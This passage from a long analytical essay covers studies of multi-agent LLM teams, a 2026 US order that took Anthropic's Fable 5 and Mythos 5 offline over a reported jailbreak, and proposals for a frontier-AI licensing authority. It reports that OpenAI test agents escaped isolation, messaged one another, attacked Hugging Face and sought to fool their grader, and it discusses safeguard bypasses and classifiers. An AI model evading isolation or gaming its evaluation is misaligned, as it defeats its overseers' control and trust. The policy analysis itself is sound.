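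The finance questions divide naturally. One worker can study a company's filings while another follows news about regulators, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting does not divide in this way. In three turns, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved the materials into place and crafted it. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

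Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams gain little once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust result, but their statistics support it less strongly than that suggests. The term that measures the claimed effect, that extra agents help less when one agent is already good, passed neither of their corrections. The result that passed both is that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. Still, the 45% rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the two added task sets.

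### Did every structure get the same budget?

A team might do better than a single agent simply because it does more work. Kim and colleagues report that, to rule this out, they matched teams and single agents on total steps and on reasoning tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces as it thinks. The average was 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The stated limits allowed a single agent 10 steps but an orchestrator's workers 45 (3 agents × 3 steps × 5 rounds). The paper also gives 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for orchestrated teams, although their overall success rates were almost the same. With equal token use, those two figures should have been almost the same too. The teams probably did more computing, at least by some measures.

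This casts some doubt on the gains, as does a later experiment. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when one agent can't make good use of all the information it is given, which may be the case in some of the finance research. However, extra computing can't explain the teams' losses on PlanCraft, since it should have improved their results.

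### How far errors spread

Kim and colleagues' most striking figures concern errors:

| Structure | Overall success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, so it does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a rate about 1.2 times as high. Error amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other differences between the structures.

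Orchestrators reduced some kinds of mistake, but their teams did not have a higher overall success rate than teams of peers. Agents contradicted themselves in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases when working alone, 11.5% when working with peers and 9.1% when working with an orchestrator. They forgot relevant facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases when working alone and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Misunderstandings and conflicting assignments were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in orchestrated teams.

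Kim and Liu emphasise that a formula based on the results correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of unseen configurations. Those configurations came from the same sets of tasks as the results. When Kim and colleagues tried the formula on three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for each, but an orchestrated or peer team did better every time.

### Faulty agents and lost messages

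Huang, Zhou and colleagues had earlier made a stronger case for hierarchy in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). They took six existing team designs, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each produce mistakes. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging written answers. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next.

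Huang and colleagues explain that the top agent in the hierarchical teams saw several answers to the same problem, so it could reject a bad one. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was usually the only one writing the code. The comparison may therefore show the value of a second answer as much as that of a hierarchy. In the main tests, the top agent was also never the faulty one.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. They ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, and in most runs they delayed, damaged or removed a message between agents. Flat teams still succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

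But the names mean different things in the two studies. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team was one supervisor with one worker, so the supervisor had no second answer to compare with the worker's. Their flat team was a linear chain with an extra link that sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision. Almost all of the flat team's advantage came from cases where a fault affected the handover of that evidence. In those cases, the extra link carried a copy from before the fault. When a fault affected an earlier message, the structures performed almost identically.

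In both studies, teams did well when the agent making the decision had another source of information, which many orchestrated teams lack. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that workers in a tree of agents do different parts of the task, so adding workers adds no redundancy. The ability to send work back may matter too. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), tests by Jia and colleagues found that designs with feedback neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear design collapse. It cautions that the tests used artificial faults and only three designs.

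### Central plans and self-organising teams

Other experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether agents should divide the work themselves. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents sets of 20 programming jobs. Some teams had their jobs assigned in advance and others chose for themselves. The typical team with assigned jobs finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, and the typical self-organising team 0.88 times as fast. Self-organising agents overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the work they depended on was ready. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs.

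The assigned teams spent longer waiting for their slowest members, because nobody else could take over a delayed job. The researchers had fixed the assignments beforehand, and no orchestrator directed the teams as they worked. The experiment therefore tests advance planning more than live central control, in which an orchestrator could make mistakes or become overloaded during the work.

No structure could go faster than the jobs allowed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can speed it up by at most

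1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can run in parallel, five agents can finish at most 3.6 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, the limit is 1.2 times as fast, even with no time lost to coordination.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reports a result less favourable to central coordination. In an experiment with 25,000 tasks and up to 256 agents, the best teams worked in a fixed order but let each agent choose its own role. They did 14% better than centrally coordinated teams and 44% better than teams that had to organise everything themselves. With weaker models, a rigid structure did better than autonomy. This resembles the aircraft carriers, where crews could use discretion because they were well trained and worked within firm procedures.

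### Why a checker helps, and what it costs

A calculation shows why these results vary so much. Suppose three workers do different parts of a task and each gets its part wrong 10% of the time. If the answer needs all three parts, the team is right 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. If an orchestrator finds and corrects 70% of the mistakes, each worker's error rate falls to 3% and the team is right 0.97³ = 91.3% of the time.

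The orchestrator can also make mistakes when it combines the parts. If it spoils 5% of the answers that would have been right, success falls to 86.7%. If it spoils 20%, success is back to about 73%, and the team gains nothing from all the extra messages.

If three workers each answered the whole question, and each was wrong 10% of the time with unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would do better still and be right 97.2% of the time. Agents that run on the same model probably share many of their mistakes, just as redundant servers can share a fault.

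Orchestrators have to condense what they receive, and they lose some of it. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) traced facts through teams and found that many reached the agent that merged the reports but were missing from its response. Workers may also have to wait while the orchestrator reads everything. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. This limit isn't universal, since one model did best with seven agents in their tests of larger teams, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents.

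Assigning an agent to review work also doesn't ensure that it catches errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes planting an error in six common systems for running agent teams. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with reviewers. A reviewer may also see no sign of a problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed part of a message, 76.2% of the resulting failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble.

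Mistakes by agents higher in the hierarchy tend to do more damage. Huang and colleagues found that programming teams did worse when the agent assigning tasks was faulty than when the agent writing code was. A compromised orchestrator exposes the whole team, because every worker takes instructions from it and every result passes through it.

In *Width, Memory, and Delay*, Kuznetsov (2026) disputes some theorists' claim that flat teams of identical agents have a minimum error rate that only a hierarchy can lower. He argues that they confuse having no hierarchy with having no memory. If he is right, designers could improve some teams by giving the agents better memories instead of a supervisor.

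### What benchmarks leave out

These experiments measure success on tasks with known answers, or at least agreed tests, whereas Cybersyn's engineers and Chile's truck owners did not agree on what would count as success. Unlike Soviet ministries, the agents also had no budgets to protect, and unlike officials in Xinjiang, they had no reason to fear contradicting the centre. A worker agent's honest reports to an orchestrator in a test are therefore weak evidence of how people, or agents working for rival firms, would report to a central authority.

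The runs were also short. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams averaged 44 turns, and each team's work ended with the task. A benchmark that starts over with every task would miss slow problems, such as the fading skills of the operators Bainbridge described or the defect that lay hidden in Microsoft's gateway for months.

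## The 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The agent teams in those experiments all ran on models that their makers could withdraw, and Anthropic withdrew one before the researchers had finished. In June 2026, the US government forced a much more sudden withdrawal with an export-control order, which restricts what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic responded by closing two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to all users worldwide. The government lifted the order 18 days later. It explained little of its reasoning publicly, so much of the record comes from Anthropic, which disputed the order.

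### From launch to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had given a model called Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic set up the programme, Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix those flaws first.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two successors that shared one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It released Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to catch some harmless requests, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking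 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, without finding one, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

By the end of that week, the government had a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a narrower way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials, according to a source in Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* adds that Amazon went to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. As far as the public accounts show, the warning reached a finance official before it reached anyone whose job was to test AI models.

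Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order required the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Axios's sources said the company had 90 minutes to comply.

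Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. The company called the order a misunderstanding and objected that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But it said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic chose one because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

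Nationality is much harder to check than location. A website can usually guess which country a visitor is in from their internet address, but that does not distinguish a Canadian in Boston from an American at the next desk. US export rules can treat the Canadian's access as an export, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing leaves the country.

Many requests also come from other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses had built the models into sales systems, coding tools and automated agents. Anthropic might know that its customer was an American bank without knowing the citizenship of the employee who typed the question. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, so companies had little reason to prepare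 for such an order.

The order allowed no foreign users, so an imperfect check would not have satisfied it. Suppose a model has 100 million users, half of them foreign, and the company improvises a test that stops 99% of the foreign users. Half a million would still get in. Rejecting every doubtful case would also shut out many Americans. The company had 90 minutes and no test, so it could only leave a model on or switch it off.

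Engineers and officials often face this problem, where the only available control affects far more than its target. It follows from Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are situations it must treat differently. The order distinguished between two kinds of user, but the company's only immediate response affected both alike. A power grid's relays can disconnect one small section, but Anthropic had no small section that it could disconnect with confidence.

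The order was broader than the threat. It covered British and Canadian researchers, whom an order aimed at hostile states would not normally include. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" because it barred such people from research and development at Anthropic. The shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend American computer systems.

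Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government made the restriction more selective by approving a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic could then admit organisations on a list instead of checking the nationality of every possible user. This was practical because Mythos 5 had few customers and Anthropic already knew who they were. Fable 5 had no such list and stayed offline.

### The conditions of return

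In those two weeks, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government and trained an additional classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The classifier is therefore also a coarse control, though on a much smaller scale, and programmers whose requests it blocks still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

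The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use of its models to the government, and help write standards for later models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

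Anthropic published a longer list of its own commitments. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to officials quickly, provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

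With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the same question. Anthropic defended Fable 5 on the first two factors, arguing that weaker models could do the same things and that the bypass was narrow. The government never said which of the four factors concerned it.

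### How strong was the security case?

An official who heard about the bypass on 12 June had good reasons for alarm. Fable 5 was the public version of a model that Anthropic said had the strongest cybersecurity abilities in the world. Nobody outside the company could immediately tell how far the method reached. A government can restore access to a model within days but can't undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. If such an attack would do 100 times as much damage as a needless shutdown, stopping the model makes sense whenever that would prevent an attack with more than a 1% chance of happening.

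Anthropic's warnings had also strengthened the government's case. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps advertising its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

It is unclear whether the shutdown prevented anything, and this is the weak point in the calculation. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, made the general point to Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. If so, an attacker could have switched to one of them that evening.

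Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. By Anthropic's account, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but strong safeguards can still have a serious hole. Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He did not say that the original concern had been mistaken.

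The Next Web mentions anonymous and unconfirmed reports that officials feared a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass. That fear would explain an order about foreign nationals, but not why it covered Anthropic's British staff.

On the available evidence, the decision to act on 12 June is easier to defend than the decision to keep Fable 5 offline until the 30th. On the first evening, officials had to assume the method might do more than Amazon had shown. Running the same test on other models should have taken days at most. The government may also have wanted time to check the new classifier, but it has not said so.

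Commerce could stop the models without clearly understanding them, even though the department included people who tested such models. It is unclear whether anyone asked them before sending the order. Gleave said things felt "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wanted a government agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test their models. She thought neither industry nor government should have full control.

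Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compared AI companies to players who want to referee their own match, and argued that the government should have the authority despite its present limitations. The events of June give him some support, because both Anthropic and Amazon had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was the main judge of whether its own model was dangerous, and Amazon, which raised the alarm, sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud.

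Some observers suspected a different motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

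In the same month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, which suggests that it was not only pursuing Anthropic. It made this request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it waited until after a launch to act against Anthropic, and then issued an order. The government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of that difference came from the models and how much from the companies' relations with the administration.

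### Executive Order 14409

The government was already supposed to be setting up a regular process for such cases. On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to set up two things.

The first is a classified benchmark of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Officials were to develop it and choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models cross the threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

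The second is a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners receive the model, which would normally happen before public release, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section. A later section of the order preserves every department's existing legal powers, including export control. The Commerce Department therefore did not need Executive Order 14409 to act against Fable 5, and the order did not prevent it from doing so.

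An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access. Hours before the planned signing ceremony in May, Trump refused to sign it because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had reportedly led the opposition to that draft. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that he called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

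Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA applies the label whether or not the developer takes part in the program, using a benchmark the developer can't see or contest. He describes the order correctly. The label imposes no duties by itself, but it could still matter a good deal in practice. A department considering export controls would have an official finding that the model is dangerous, and the developer would have no way to challenge it.

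*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, finds that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered model and provided no new money. The briefing also warns that storing sensitive details about models and cyber threats together in federal systems could attract attackers.

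Toner has a more basic objection to any scheme built around release dates. Companies are under strong commercial pressure to launch quickly, so any work required before a launch will tend to be rushed. A model can also do harm before its release, if employees misuse it or someone steals it. She would instead have outsiders assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. In July, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At least one of the OpenAI models was an internal model not yet available to the public, which supports her argument.

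### The framework that few people have seen

The government met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but did not describe its contents. On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

They did not present the framework to anyone else. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios, says an official commented that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, so classification does not explain the decision. The same report says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google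 had commented on a draft, so three of the companies that the framework covers knew more about it than the public or most of their competitors did.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Such rules are awkward for a small developer. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that a company without a briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it could not read. Publishing the framework might help attackers if it revealed exactly what the benchmark tests, but the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, the deadlines and any right of appeal.

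The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What remains when a restriction is lifted

In *Locked Down*, an essay written the day after the White House declined to publish the framework, Anton Leicht argues that these episodes form a pattern. An official becomes alarmed about one danger, such as jailbreaks, the theft of a model or the copying of its abilities, and imposes a sweeping restriction. Companies and commentators protest, and the government partly retreats. But "something usually sticks", so the next alarm begins with some restrictions already in place. Nobody has to plan this result, and Leicht thinks most of the officials involved would rather not have the job.

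He gives several reasons why the companies do not resist. They fear that defiance would provoke something worse, and some of them are increasingly worried about their own models. They also depend on the government's goodwill, and the government depends on their technology. Once the NSA sees every important model first, it can keep asking for a few more days of testing without refusing anything.

States have sometimes failed to restrict a technology. Leicht's own example, which Girnus also raised in June, is the attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption. Encryption software was easy to copy, so no single company could withdraw it. Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so one letter was enough to take it offline. The same letter would not have stopped people from using a model they had already downloaded.

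Officials gave way at least three times in the spring and summer of 2026:

| Measure | What officials gave up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Draft executive order | 60 of the 90 days of early access | A voluntary period of up to 30 days |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The licence requirement, after 18 days | A stricter classifier, commitments about future models, and the right to reimpose the controls |
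| Limit on GPT-5.6 | The limit, after 13 days | An example of a developer waiting for approval |

The table broadly fits Leicht's account, but the 18 days are evidence against its most pessimistic version. He expects that developers will increasingly have to ask permission and will frequently be refused, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both received permission within three weeks. Some of the constraints that remained also predated the order. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for almost two years, and it had voluntarily restricted Mythos in April.

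Leicht also wrote after these events and used them as examples, so they aren't an independent test of his argument. Almost any reversal leaves some trace, if only a memory, and the argument would be hard to refute if every trace counted as confirmation. It matters more whether the traces change what companies do.

If The AZB's account of the letter is accurate, the government can reimpose the controls, so Anthropic's commitments are probably voluntary only in the sense that it could break them and risk losing its best models again. Other developers have seen this happen. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order on Fable 5 effectively turned the voluntary framework into a licence, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Its main evidence is the release of GPT-5.6.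 OpenAI had planned an open launch but switched to a limited one on 26 June at the government's request. It launched the model fully on 9 July, after the administration had reportedly approved it. OpenAI said at the time that such a process should not become the long-term default.

That evidence is suggestive, but OpenAI might have agreed to the request even if the government had left Fable 5 alone, because the commercial value of good relations with Washington was reason enough. A clearer test will come if a developer releases a model without first offering it to the government, even though the NSA considers the model covered. If the Commerce Department then does nothing, the framework is voluntary and Leicht has overstated the order's lasting effect. He doubts that any sane developer would take the risk. If he is right, the test may never happen, and the government will have gained most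 of the power of a licensing authority without a vote in Congress.

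## Proposals for one authority or one project over frontier AI

Congress could create such a licensing authority openly, and by late 2026 the head of Anthropic was asking it to do so. The authority could block the training or release of a model but would not develop models itself. Others have proposed a single project, under which only one organisation could develop the most capable AI. The government would merge the other developers into that organisation or shut them down.

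A single authority over frontier AI centralises the power to approve and stop work but leaves most decisions to competing companies, much as a regulator certifies airliners that other companies build. A single project centralises those decisions too, like a state monopoly that builds every airliner, and removes the rivals who know enough to notice its mistakes.

### A breach in July and a voluntary accord

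Support for a gatekeeper grew after OpenAI lost control of a test in July 2026. The company was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*, they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents also looked for ways to fool the system that graded them, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances but helped the group.

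The attack happened during a test, so an authority that approved only public releases would have had nothing to block. To prevent it, an authority would have needed some say in how companies train and test models internally.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the breach in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of development, and the United States to seek an understanding with China.

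The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but the US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not. As Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing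 method.

A few days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a Super Intelligence Force. Neither the accord nor the appointment gave anyone the legal power to block a model.

### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei asked for that power on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He had made a similar request on 10 June, writing that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government took his company's models offline.

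The new essay outlines a law with five elements. The fullest account of them outside the essay is in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
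3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and officials could extend the wait.
5. Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. Officials could stop the training or use of any that did not.

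The second and fifth elements would make the government a gatekeeper well before a model reached the public. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with no human involvement. If a model could produce a better successor in 60 days, a company with no limit could go through about six generations a year. A 90-day wait before each one would lengthen a generation to 150 days and reduce the number to two or three a year. The same wait would have much less effect on a company that needs a year for each generation.

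Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). It is also trying a waiting period of only 14 days.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They also say they want many companies to succeed, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, so the proposal is not a step towards a single project.

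To place such limits, developers need a common measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigned the probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model that raises that probability to one in five has a perplexity of 5.

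Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become much more capable. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code that outsiders can't check.

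Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Those omissions matter because the plan depends on an agreement between competitors, and OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone can't tell whether the others have done the same. An agreement to hold back products may also conflict with competition law, and Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support. Amodei's plan deals with cheating more clearly, since a law can bind a company that would prefer not to sign an agreement.

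### Who would control the gatekeeper?

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser who later opposed the 90-day draft of the executive order, accused Anthropic on X of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year is a small expense for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it would ruin most start-ups.

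Amodei's proposal avoids part of this objection because it covers only companies at or near the frontier. Its speed limit would also hold back the leading companies more than those trying to catch up, at least if officials applied it to models that raise the highest level of capability, as Anthropic does in its trial. However, a new company that reached the frontier would still have to satisfy an authority that had worked closely with its rivals for years.

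Other critics think Anthropic wants too little regulation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. If Bullock is right, the lobbying fits Sacks's general suspicion that Anthropic is trying to shape the rules, but not his view that it wants to burden everyone else with strict ones. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

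A gatekeeper also needs to know which models to stop. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the required tests and risk reports would have much force. He notes that Anthropic already had a safety framework and wrote a second one to comply with the California law SB 53.

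This objection seems stronger than the charge of capture, because even an honest and independent authority would face it. But an authority that can't predict a model's dangers could still be useful, because it could act on evidence such as the July breach. Poor information can also lead an authority to stop a model for too long, as the June shutdown shows.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about the state. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argued that a central authority with enough power to control computing would itself be dangerous, and he preferred existing law and flexible standards. His argument applies most directly to a worldwide regulator. A national authority that had to give reasons and answer to courts would be easier to restrain, although officials may not volunteer their reasons,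 as the government's handling of Fable 5 showed.

Some politicians would go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they could pass a bill but may meet resistance from the White House. Trump could veto whichever version they pass.

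### Replacing the companies with one project

Some people think that regulation will not be enough and that the state should take over frontier AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and should not control such a militarily important technology. He expected the US government to run some form of national project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps with the companies as contractors.

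Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea of a single project in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hadshar and Davidson considered racing, security and the concentration of power, and found a clear answer on only some of these.

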